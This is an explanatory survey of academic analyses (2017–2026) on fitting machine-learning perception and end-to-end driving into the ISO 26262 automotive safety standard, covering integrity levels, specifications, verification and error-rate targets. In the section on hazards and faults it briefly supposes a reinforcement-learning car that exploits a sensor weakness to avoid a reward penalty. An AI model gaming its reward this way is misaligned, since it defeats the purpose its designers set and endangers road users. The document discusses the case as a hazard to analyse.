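# Can ISO 26262 accommodate machine-learning components? The academic analyses from 2017 to 2026

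## What ISO 26262 requires of software

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of those systems, such as a steering motor that turns by itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in November 2011, adapting IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to cars. A vehicle can be approved for sale in Europe without complying with ISO 26262, but most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. Under German liability law, carmakers are also expected to prove that their development was state of the art, and full compliance typically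 counts as the minimum for that.

Part 6 of the standard governs software, and its drafters had in mind programs that people write, or generate, from a specification. Driver assistance and automated driving now depend on deep neural networks to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, partly because nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. These networks learn their behaviour from examples. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review made with Swedish vehicle companies, describes such perception as a prerequisite for the higher levels of automation. A manufacturer that gives a safety-critical task to a trained model therefore needs to know whether it can still use the standard, the industry's accepted basis for a safety argument.

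In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined where machine learning conflicts with the standard and how ISO could change it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) then went through Part 6 requirement by requirement in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Both analyses use the 2011 edition, which covers passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, so their counts of methods and the ratings they quote apply to that edition. The second edition, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. It was still the baseline for production vehicles when Salako and Muhammad (2026) surveyed the standards in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

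### From a hazard to an integrity level

In automatic braking for pedestrians, a camera films the road, software works out whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, and a controller applies the brakes. Development under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list the function's possible malfunctions and pair each with a driving situation. For example, the brakes might stay off when someone steps into a town street, or slam on without cause on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

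The engineers then rate each pair on three scales. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, a study for the US transit authorities, set them out:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and expresses how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and expresses how easily the driver or someone else can avert the harm. At C2, for instance, 90 to 99% of drivers could do so; at C3, fewer than 90%.

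A table in Part 3 of the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A is QM (quality management), which means that normal quality control is enough. The table, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces for classes 1 and above, follows the sum of the three class numbers: 10, which requires the worst rating on all three scales, gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

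The demands on perception software tend to rise when no human is ready to take over. For the pedestrian in the town street, S3 and E4 are plausible. If an attentive driver can normally still brake, controllability is C2 and the result is ASIL C. If the car drives itself and nobody is ready to take over, controllability becomes C3 and the same failure gets ASIL D. These ratings are illustrative, since carmakers mostly keep theirs private. For a generic 40-foot bus, Becker and colleagues rated the hazards of automatic emergency braking between ASIL A and ASIL C. The bus driver's training kept the ratings down, and they warn that this may not hold at levels of automation where no trained operator is on board.

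Next the engineers write a safety goal for the hazard, for example that the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path. The goal takes the hazard's ASIL. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements, each of which inherits the ASIL. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. In the driverless car, a software requirement to detect every pedestrian within a given distance would therefore inherit ASIL D.

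### The V model and the method tables

Part 6 follows the V model. Developers work down the left side, turning the software safety requirements into an architecture of components and then designing and writing the individual units. They also verify each more detailed design against the one before it. They then work up the right side, testing the units, the integrated software and finally the embedded software against its safety requirements.

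In the braking example, the architecture might have one component that detects pedestrians, another that tracks them and a third that decides when to brake. Each component gets a specification, and reviewers and testers check the code against it. The results go into the safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A reader can then trace a piece of code back through the requirements to the hazard, but only if each step has a specification to check against.

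For most of these activities, Part 6 has a table of methods. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in 16 groups (75 in the 2017 paper). Some are rules of good practice that prevent faults, such as avoiding recursion, limiting the use of pointers and following naming conventions. Verification and testing methods, such as inspections and measures of how much code the tests exercise, help developers find and repair faults. Fault-tolerance methods stop the remaining faults from causing failures. Many of the rules make sense only for a programming language. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, notes that ISO 26262 recommends MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C code.

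ISO 26262 rates each method for each ASIL as highly recommended (++), recommended (+), or having no recommendation for or against it (o). The table for error handling in the software architecture is an example.

| Mechanism | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
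| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Static recovery returns the software to a sound state, for instance by repeating a computation. Graceful degradation prioritizes some functions so that a failure does the least damage to safety. For example, an overloaded braking computer might drop a comfort feature and keep detecting pedestrians. Independent parallel redundancy runs separate paths side by side, which may contain dissimilar software. At ASIL C, only graceful degradation has the top rating. At ASIL D, the developer of the braking function would also need a second, independent path.

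An assessor judges whether the development has achieved the objectives of each clause, and ZVEI describes fulfilled requirements as indications that it has. The tables are therefore not quite a checklist. A developer has some room to argue that a different method achieves the same objectives, but must justify that claim.

### Rigour in place of a measured error rate

Salay and Czarnecki sum up the idea behind Part 6 as a "safety assurance principle", under which adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The ASIL determines how much rigour is adequate. The principle does not require developers to measure how often the software fails.

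Engineers used to express safety requirements as maximum probabilities of failure, but Azevedo, Parker and colleagues point out in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* that methods for estimating the probability of software failure are immature. ASILs therefore express how strict the requirements are without such a number. The standard does set numerical targets for hardware, whose parts fail at random. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) cites a rate of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour for ASIL D, or one failure in a hundred million hours.

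Van Eikema Hommes observes that ISO 26262 prescribes a process but sets no performance targets for the finished product, and that it does not further define "unreasonable risk". The acceptable level of risk is only implicit in the table that assigns the ASILs. ZVEI reminds developers that software built to an ASIL can still contain errors. Confidence in the software therefore depends on whether the prescribed methods remove faults from that kind of software. If a method cannot work on a component, the confidence it was supposed to provide is missing, and there is no measured failure rate to replace it.

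### ASIL decomposition

A developer who cannot bring a component up to a high ASIL has another option. ASIL decomposition replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would be enough to achieve the safety goal by itself, and assigns them to sufficiently independent elements of the system. Each element may then have a lower ASIL. The rules are in Part 9, in a clause that ISO (2018) titles "Requirements decomposition with respect to ASIL tailoring". *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits, which for an ASIL D requirement are:

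- ASIL C and ASIL A
- ASIL B and ASIL B
- ASIL D and QM

Engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) denotes an ASIL B requirement derived from an ASIL D one. Azevedo and colleagues explain that if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts must add up to the original level. They also report anecdotal evidence that cost rises most between B and C, which makes two ASIL B elements an attractive way to meet an ASIL D requirement.

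ASIL decomposition depends on the two elements being independent, because one fault can disable both if they share a power supply or a piece of code. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both requirements keep the initial ASIL if the elements are not sufficiently independent.

Redundancy can also protect against one hazard but not another. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a wheel with an electric and a friction brake. The wheel loses braking only if both fail, so the two brakes can share the ASIL of that hazard. Either one alone can brake with the wrong force, so each must meet the full ASIL of that second hazard. Similarly, if a camera path and a radar path can each trigger the brakes, they can share the ASIL for a missed pedestrian. But a false alarm from either can stop the car on the motorway, so decomposition cannot lower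 the ASIL that each path must meet for that hazard.

### Malfunctions and performance limits

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and expressly excludes a system's nominal performance. If a memory fault freezes the pedestrian detector and the car fails to brake, that is a matter of functional safety. But the car may also fail to brake when every part works as designed, because the camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. That hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF also includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually brakes in time.

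Under this division, a detector that misses a pedestrian because it was inadequately trained belongs mainly to SOTIF, which Salay and Czarnecki say covers performance limits, including those of machine-learning algorithms. They add that SOTIF, then still in preparation, addresses these limits in hazard analysis and vehicle-level testing but has no detailed software requirements like those in Part 6. They therefore look to Part 6 for rules on building the component, and expect their proposals to apply to SOTIF cases too. ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification for artificial intelligence in vehicles, builds on both standards.

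### Trained models and their error rates

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters or weights. A modern deep neural network can have hundreds of millions of them, according to Borg and colleagues. In supervised learning, which Salay and Czarnecki focus on, people collect example inputs paired with the right outputs, such as camera images labelled for whether they contain a pedestrian. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Programmers write the learning algorithm but not the rule that the trained model uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post.

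Developers divide the examples into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to choose settings, such as the number of layers in the network. It also helps reveal overfitting, where a model has learned accidental details of the training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how often the model is wrong. The two kinds of error that matter for braking are false negatives, where the model misses a pedestrian, and false positives, where it detects a pedestrian who is not there.

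A developer can correct a program that fails a known test, but Salay and colleagues observe that a trained model seldom gets everything right even on its test data, so designers must assume that it will sometimes fail. They can only estimate how often it will fail on the road, because the true error rate covers all the inputs the model could meet, and a test set is a finite sample of them. If a model missed no pedestrians in 10,000 independent and representative images of them, the result would show, at 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000.

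Test sets may also be unrepresentative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so data from ordinary driving may contain few of them, and the average error rate can be low even when the rate at dusk or in snow is high. Even an accurate long-run error rate may not match what one car experiences over a limited number of journeys. The developer of a pedestrian detector therefore has an uncertain estimate of its failure rate, and Part 6 contains no failure-rate limit for software to compare it with.

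## Where machine learning conflicts with the standard: the analyses of 2017 and 2018

Salay and colleagues searched the ten parts of the 2011 edition for software rules that would have to change if a component were a trained model. They found conflicts in five areas: the definition of a hazard, the analysis of faults, the use of training sets, the level at which developers apply machine learning, and the methods in Part 6. They made a recommendation to ISO for each area.

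### Hazards and faults

Under ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour. But a driver who overestimates an automated steering function may stop watching the road, and may in time lose the skill to step in. The standard already calls for mitigating foreseeable misuse. Salay and colleagues consider that too simple, because a driver can lose skill without any misuse or malfunction. They recommend widening the definition of a hazard to include harm from complex interactions between people and vehicles.

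Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, can produce stranger hazards. A car that loses reward for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. Salay and colleagues think the existing rules can deal with this hazard, since its cause is a fault in the reward function.

Some machine-learning faults, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network structure, have no counterpart in a hand-written program. Salay and colleagues would have the standard require tools for detecting these faults, such as tools that trace misclassifications back to bad training data. They see no need to change the analysis of failures, because the component still fails as faulty code does, by giving a wrong output for some input.

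### Specifications and training sets

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, had already described the conflict over specifications in 2012, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. In the V model, each layer of the design serves as the specification for the next, and reviewers check that the lower layer neither contradicts the upper one nor adds behaviour to it. Suppose the safety goal is to prevent unintended emergency braking. Engineers might refine it into a requirement that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. This step requires a model of the world that connects "unintended" with "no obstacle", and further models of what an obstacle looks like to a sensor. If these models are complete, every possible input has a defined reaction, and a tester can check the software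 against it.

A complete model can still be wrong. Airbag controllers recognise an accident by the car's acceleration, and Spanfelner and colleagues cite a German court case from 2009 in which a pothole produced the same acceleration, set off the airbag and led to an accident. The airbag rule was explicit, so engineers could analyse its weaknesses in advance. For object recognition, they have only samples, and even thousands of hours of labelled driving cover a very small part of all possible situations. The rule for the rest is formed only when developers tune or train the system.

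This leaves a gap between the safety goals and the software requirements. Unit tests can show that each artificial neuron and the learning algorithm work correctly, but an assessor can't tell from those results whether the car will brake when it should. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that classic verification becomes "largely ineffective" with respect to the safety goals. They propose accepting some residual risk and using statistical tests to show that violations of a safety goal are rare enough, much as ISO 26262 does for random hardware failures. That would give software the kind of numerical limit that Part 6 lacks.

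Salay and colleagues apply the argument to pedestrians. They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. A description of a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs fits many pedestrians, but Salay and Czarnecki point out that it leaves out someone in a wheelchair. If no complete rule exists, some form of learning from examples may be the only way to build the function.

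The training set cannot replace the missing specification. A requirement to detect every pedestrian within 30 metres also covers people who have never been photographed, whereas 100,000 labelled images give the right answer only for those images. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to the examples, so the model's agreement with them is not an independent check. The streets may also come to differ from the training data as a city changes.

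Part 6 also leaves little room for a known error rate. Because it requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, Salay and Czarnecki infer that every failed test is serious at every ASIL. That is reasonable for a program, but a trained model seldom passes every test.

Salay and colleagues, however, narrow the problem to the step from the training data to the behaviour of the trained model, which remains unspecified. The requirement "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but engineers can state it completely and trace it to a hazard. They can also specify the data, for example how many images must show children, or people at dusk, and then check the collection against that specification. Nobody can prove such a collection complete, but software testers have the same difficulty with their test cases and use coverage measures instead.

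Salay and Czarnecki recommend making the rule depend on whether engineers can fully specify the function. If they can, ISO could require conventional programming. Otherwise, it should drop the demand for a complete specification and ask for a partial one where possible. For example, Salay and Czarnecki think engineers can specify and program a function that detects obstacles within 10 metres, but not one that detects pedestrians.

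Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar-based emergency brake that might mistake a coke can or a gully cover for a car, because the radar does not register height. They classify the link between real vehicles and radar reflections as underspecified too. A programmed component that interprets sensor data can therefore have the same gap in its specification as a trained one, so avoiding machine learning does not always close the gap.

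### End-to-end driving systems

ISO 26262 describes a software architecture as a hierarchy of components and their interactions. This structure lets an assessor understand a complex system piece by piece, and lets engineers combine proofs about the parts into a proof about the whole. In the braking example, an assessor can check separately whether the detector found the pedestrian and whether the decision component reacted properly.

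With end-to-end learning, developers train one model to turn sensor data into driving commands. Salay and colleagues give the example of a network that Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained in 2016 to steer from raw sensor data, without separate components for finding lanes or planning a path. Such a system has no units that a team could specify, build and test independently of the architecture. The network has layers, but these are a general-purpose structure for running whatever function training produces.

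Salay and colleagues argue that even if a researcher finds a part of the trained network that seems to detect lanes, nobody designed that part, and retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it arbitrarily. A safety argument that relied on it might no longer hold after the next software update. They add that a system trained end to end can in some cases need exponentially more data than one with a programmed architecture.

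They therefore recommend in the body of the paper that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. Their conclusion is stricter and would have the standard allow machine learning only at the component level. They also recognize that a developer could satisfy the wording of such a rule with one enormous component. The standard guards against this by restricting the size of components and requiring each to have a coherent purpose, but an assessor cannot easily judge the complexity of a network that nobody can interpret.

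Carmakers have nevertheless put end-to-end systems on the road. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end stack for core driving and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel for redundancy and guardrails. Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and the British company Wayve trains a single model for the whole driving task. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach had been much easier to debug but "codifying human values was really difficult". His reasons match both sides of the 2017 analysis, that separate components help people find faults and that some of what a driver must do is hard to specify.

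Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is more critical of single end-to-end systems. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on them introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, and it uses large learned models itself. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a design that includes a structured representation of the world and a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, that underlies the driver, the simulator and a "critic" that evaluates driving. Waymo (2026) adds that the system combines fast sensor fusion for immediate control with slower models that reason about unusual scenes.

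These systems show that end-to-end driving is practical, which Salay and colleagues did not dispute. They objected that an assessor could not apply the standard's component-by-component argument to it. NVIDIA's parallel stack is one way around this, because engineers can still divide a classical stack into specified units. How much the arrangement improves safety depends on whether the classical stack can prevent the learned stack's dangerous actions.

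### Determinism and instability

Salay and colleagues describe a problem related to nondeterminism, which they call instability, but they list no determinism requirement that machine learning breaks. A training algorithm improves the parameters in small steps and can end at any of several good solutions, so even two runs on the same data may produce models that differ greatly in structure, though they may behave alike. A developer who retrains a pedestrian detector therefore cannot assume that earlier debugging, or parts of an earlier safety assessment, still apply.

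Once developers freeze the parameters, the model computes the same function each time, apart from small rounding differences. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a graphics processor (GPU) working in parallel may change the order of the additions between runs. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, shuffled lists of a million numbers and found that the sums changed by a few times 10<sup>−13</sup>. Lower-precision arithmetic makes the rounding coarser. For a detector, such a difference would matter mainly when a score lies almost exactly on the threshold between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

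Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did so in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* for the linear layers of language models, which account for most of the computation. All seven of their test cases gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, whereas none matched on all three with the manufacturer's standard routines. They note that repeated runs on a single device are typically identical already. They did not test driving models, but those also rely on matrix multiplication. Differences between devices could matter to a carmaker because Part 6 calls for a unit-test environment as close as possible to the target, and a team may use data-centre GPUs to test a model that will run on a chip in the car.

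A braking system also needs its answer on time, and control over timing is less complete. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, ran pairs of image-recognition models on one GPU and counted how often one model missed its deadline as the other's workload rose. On a data-centre GPU, hardware partitions kept missed deadlines close to zero for a medium-sized model, but a larger model still missed some under heavy load. On a small embedded board, a software partition isolated the models poorly because the board reached its power limit and cut its clock speed by about half. On a board with more power, the same technique worked almost as well as hardware partitioning. Martín and colleagues conclude that current GPUs cannot yet guarantee fully predictable timing in all scenarios.

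Retraining is the hardest of these to control. A team can repeat a training run by fixing the data, the random seeds and the arithmetic, but teams usually retrain to add data, which produces a new model to assess. Determinism would not supply the missing specification either. A deterministic detector that misses a pedestrian in an image will miss that pedestrian every time it processes the image.

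### The 2017 count of methods

Of the 75 methods that Salay and colleagues counted in Part 6, 34 apply to individual software units. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture around them, and they sorted the 34 methods into three classes:

- Directly usable methods are mostly black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, such as tests of boundary values. Fault injection also works, since testers can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
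- Adaptable methods include the walk-through, in which people step through the code to look for mistakes. They cannot do this directly with a network whose workings they do not understand.
- Inapplicable methods concern the code itself. A ban on using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no meaning for a trained model.

About 40% of the 34 methods fell into the inapplicable class, and the share was similar among those that were recommended or highly recommended. Many highly recommended methods were directly usable, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the detector in a driverless car, which could inherit ASIL D, would benefit least.

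Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO state the intent and expected maturity of a method rather than its details. For example, the ban on reusing variable names helps people read the code and spot errors, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted technique that makes code clearer. This would also help programmers who use functional or logic languages, which the present rules fit badly. But an assessor would then need to know which techniques count as accepted, and Salay and Czarnecki found a year later that most good practices in machine learning were not yet agreed on or documented.

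### The 2018 score for two obstacles

Salay and Czarnecki reduced the conflict to two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the lack of interpretability. Removing either one would allow some checks even if the other remained. Someone who could follow a pedestrian detector's reasoning might notice bad logic without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian is. A tester with a specification can check a network's outputs without understanding how it works internally.

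To estimate the damage, they calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would survive each obstacle. For an ASIL *a*, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of the given type. C(m) is 1 if a developer can still use the method under the given condition and 0 if not. R(m, a) is the method's weight at ASIL *a*, which is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method, 1 if it recommends it and 0 if it makes no recommendation. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged the score over the four ASILs.

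| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the weighted methods for both testing and verification no longer apply. Without interpretability, testing loses few of its methods but verification loses three quarters, because people can no longer inspect the implementation or understand an analysis of it. The scores varied little between ASILs.

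The table omits the case where both obstacles are present, as in a deep network for detecting pedestrians. Any method that remains usable despite both must also be usable despite each one alone, so the combined score can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

The appendix to the 2018 report gives ASIL ratings for only four methods, the error-handling mechanisms in the table in the previous section, and does not list the values of C(m). The following calculation is therefore only an illustration. Suppose a developer could use every mechanism except independent parallel redundancy:

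| | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of all four mechanisms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight of the three usable ones | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S(a) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The average score is 0.87. Losing redundancy would not lower the score at ASIL A and B, where the standard makes no recommendation about redundancy, but would lower it by a third at ASIL D. Salay and Czarnecki in fact consider all four mechanisms usable with machine learning, which would give a score of 1 at every level.

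The scores count methods and do not measure safety, so a fall from 1 to 0.5 does not mean that a car becomes half as safe. The formula also does not account for how many faults a method finds. The double weight for highly recommended methods is a convention, and the values of C(m) are Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of the methods in the 2011 edition. C(m) treats each method as either usable or not, however much confidence it provides. Salay and Czarnecki say that measures such as statement coverage, the share of program statements that the tests execute, suit conventional code and need substitutes for neural networks. Yet with a testing score of 0.97, few of them can have been counted as unusable. The figure is best read as the share of tests that developers could still run without understanding the model, whether or not the results would give them the information they need.

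## Proposed fixes and how far they reach towards high ASILs

### The 2018 rewrite of Part 6

Salay and Czarnecki kept the structure of Part 6 and changed or added requirements where machine learning needed them. The first addition, MLIN1, makes their preference for programming a requirement that applies before any design work starts. A developer may use machine learning only if a programmed component could not acceptably meet the safety requirement.

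This gate gives developers a reason to reshape their requirements. If one component has to detect both obstacles and pedestrians, they can split it and program the obstacle part. They can also replace a requirement with a stricter one that is easier to specify. For example, every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that brakes for all obstacles also brakes for pedestrians. But the stricter requirement is not enough if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person.

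Requirement 6.4.1ML, an amended version of the rule on software safety requirements, covers functions that only machine learning can provide. It replaces the complete specification with the strongest partial specification the developer can write and a specification of the data. The data must cover the range of inputs the component could receive and include more examples of the riskier ones, so that the error rate is lowest where errors do the most harm.

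The other new rules follow the order of development:

- **Data.** Developers must check the data against their specification and quantify its uncertainty, including sensor noise and differences between the training data and the road.
- **Model choice.** They must choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify any other choice in the safety case. The features that the model uses must be causally related to its output. The average brightness of an image would not qualify, even if it happened to correlate with pedestrians in the data.
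- **Training.** They must look for overfitting, for changes in the environment over time, and for a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) that gives too little weight to dangerous errors.
- **Test results.** They must find out why the model passed or failed a test, because a detector can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

The last rule depends on interpretability, which deep networks mostly lack, and Salay and Czarnecki say that much of what their rules require is still being researched. They also give the new rules no ASIL ratings, so it is unclear how much more a developer must do at ASIL D than at ASIL A under their rewrite.

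### What a partial specification can settle

Let F be the function that the model should compute. Salay and Czarnecki define a specification as a precondition and a postcondition such that, for every input I:

if pre(I) holds, then post(I, F(I)) holds

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification allows one or more. A partial specification can still cover infinitely many inputs, and developers can use it to check data, guide training, verify the finished model and monitor the model on the road.

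For a pedestrian classifier, which answers yes or no, the postcondition can be a necessary or a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki's example of a necessary condition, which every pedestrian meets, is being under 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Their example of a sufficient condition, which only pedestrians meet, is being a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. They consider both conditions highly likely to hold, but not certain. A shop mannequin, for instance, meets the second, and they suggest using context, such as a shop window, to exclude it.

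Together the two conditions settle some cases and leave others to the model:

| Object | Under 8 feet | Standing, with all body parts | Output the specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | no | no | not a pedestrian |
| Standing adult in full view | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Person in a wheelchair | yes | no | none |
| Fire hydrant | yes | no | none |

The specification treats the wheelchair user and the hydrant alike, so the developer still depends on training to tell them apart.

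Another kind of constraint is an invariant, a change g to the input that must leave the output the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

For example, g might shift the pedestrian slightly to the right or add snow to the scene. Testers can apply these changes to existing images and check that the classifier's answer stays the same, without specifying what a pedestrian looks like. But a classifier that misses the pedestrian both with and without snow passes this check, so the tester also needs at least one correct label.

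The sufficient condition also faces what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Software has to apply a formula such as "has two legs" to pixels, but nobody can completely specify what a leg looks like either. The condition therefore defines one unspecifiable concept through four others. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a specification language closer to images, such as a deformable part model, which represents a body as connected parts that can move relative to each other. People can inspect such a model, but developers still train it partly from examples. Height is easier to ground because sensors can measure it, although software must first decide where the object begins and ends.

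### More data and the size of the target

Salay and colleagues doubted in 2017 that more training data alone could bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, even though it is an obvious remedy when the specification leaves the hard cases to training. Their reason was the "curse of dimensionality", which means that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. A street scene that varied in only ten respects, such as lighting, clothing and posture, with ten values each, would have ten billion combinations. A network can generalize without an example of each, but nobody can guarantee that it generalizes correctly to the rare ones.

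Salay and Czarnecki left in place requirement 9.4.3, the unit-testing rule that makes every failed test serious, and this adds a practical problem. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand would produce 100 failures on a test set of 100,000 pedestrians, and developers would have to assess each one. Retraining the network to correct its output on one image may change its output on others. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system (one in which the driver may look away from the road), calls this approach of resolving every identified error the most significant constraint on applying ISO 26262 to automated driving.

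Salay and Czarnecki also say that the maximum acceptable error rate should follow from the safety requirement and its ASIL, but they give no figures. The ASIL D target for random hardware failures, 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, gives an idea of the scale. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a pedestrian detector had to meet the same limit, and every wrong frame were dangerous, the permitted error rate would be

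10<sup>-8</sup> / 108,000 ≈ 9 × 10<sup>-14</sup> per frame

or about one error in 11 trillion frames. Demonstrating the hourly rate by driving would take very long. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of no failure in t hours is e<sup>-λt</sup>. For 95% confidence this must fall to 0.05, so

t = ln(20) / 10<sup>-8</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours

without a single dangerous failure. One car would need about 34,000 years of continuous driving, and 10,000 cars would need more than three years. Strictly, the test would have to start again each time the developer retrained the model.

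This is only an analogy, since ISO 26262 sets no such target for newly developed software. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the standard allows an argument from experience for a component already in use, with a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> incidents per hour at ASIL D. But that argument requires the component to stay unchanged.

Using the per-frame figure also assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next. Suppose it misses 1% of frames and the car is in danger only after ten misses in a row. The probability of missing every frame in a given run of ten would be 10<sup>-20</sup> if the misses were independent, but 10<sup>-2</sup> if they always came together. The frame error rate alone therefore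 does not determine how dangerous the detector is.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore bases the safety argument on sequences of errors. In one example, a car waiting to turn left fails to see an oncoming vehicle over several frames and pulls out in front of it. The same errors about a distant vehicle might do no harm. The paper breaks the probability of a crash down into how often the risky situation arises, how often the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses data from German motorways to link perception errors to collisions. It found that a perception error rate below 10<sup>-5</sup> was needed to keep collisions to one in a million hours. Many errors were masked by the traffic situation or by other components. This collision target is a hundred times less strict than 10<sup>-8</sup> per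 hour.

### Redundant models

Where development alone cannot make the model good enough, Salay and Czarnecki propose surrounding it with an architecture that tolerates its errors. One option is to run several models on the same scene and have a voter compare their outputs. The car might brake if most of the models detect a pedestrian, or drive more cautiously whenever the outputs differ.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* works out how much this can gain. In its example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them. Allowing for the limited sample, the estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails when two or more miss:

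p = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> − 2p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause made two of them miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often, and 1,000 test encounters would probably not include a single such case. Shared causes exist. The BMW framework notes that radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from the background. Training can add others. In Salay and Czarnecki's example of this architecture, developers train different types of model on the same data, so a gap in the data could affect every model. The 2017 paper also recommends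 using different training sets.

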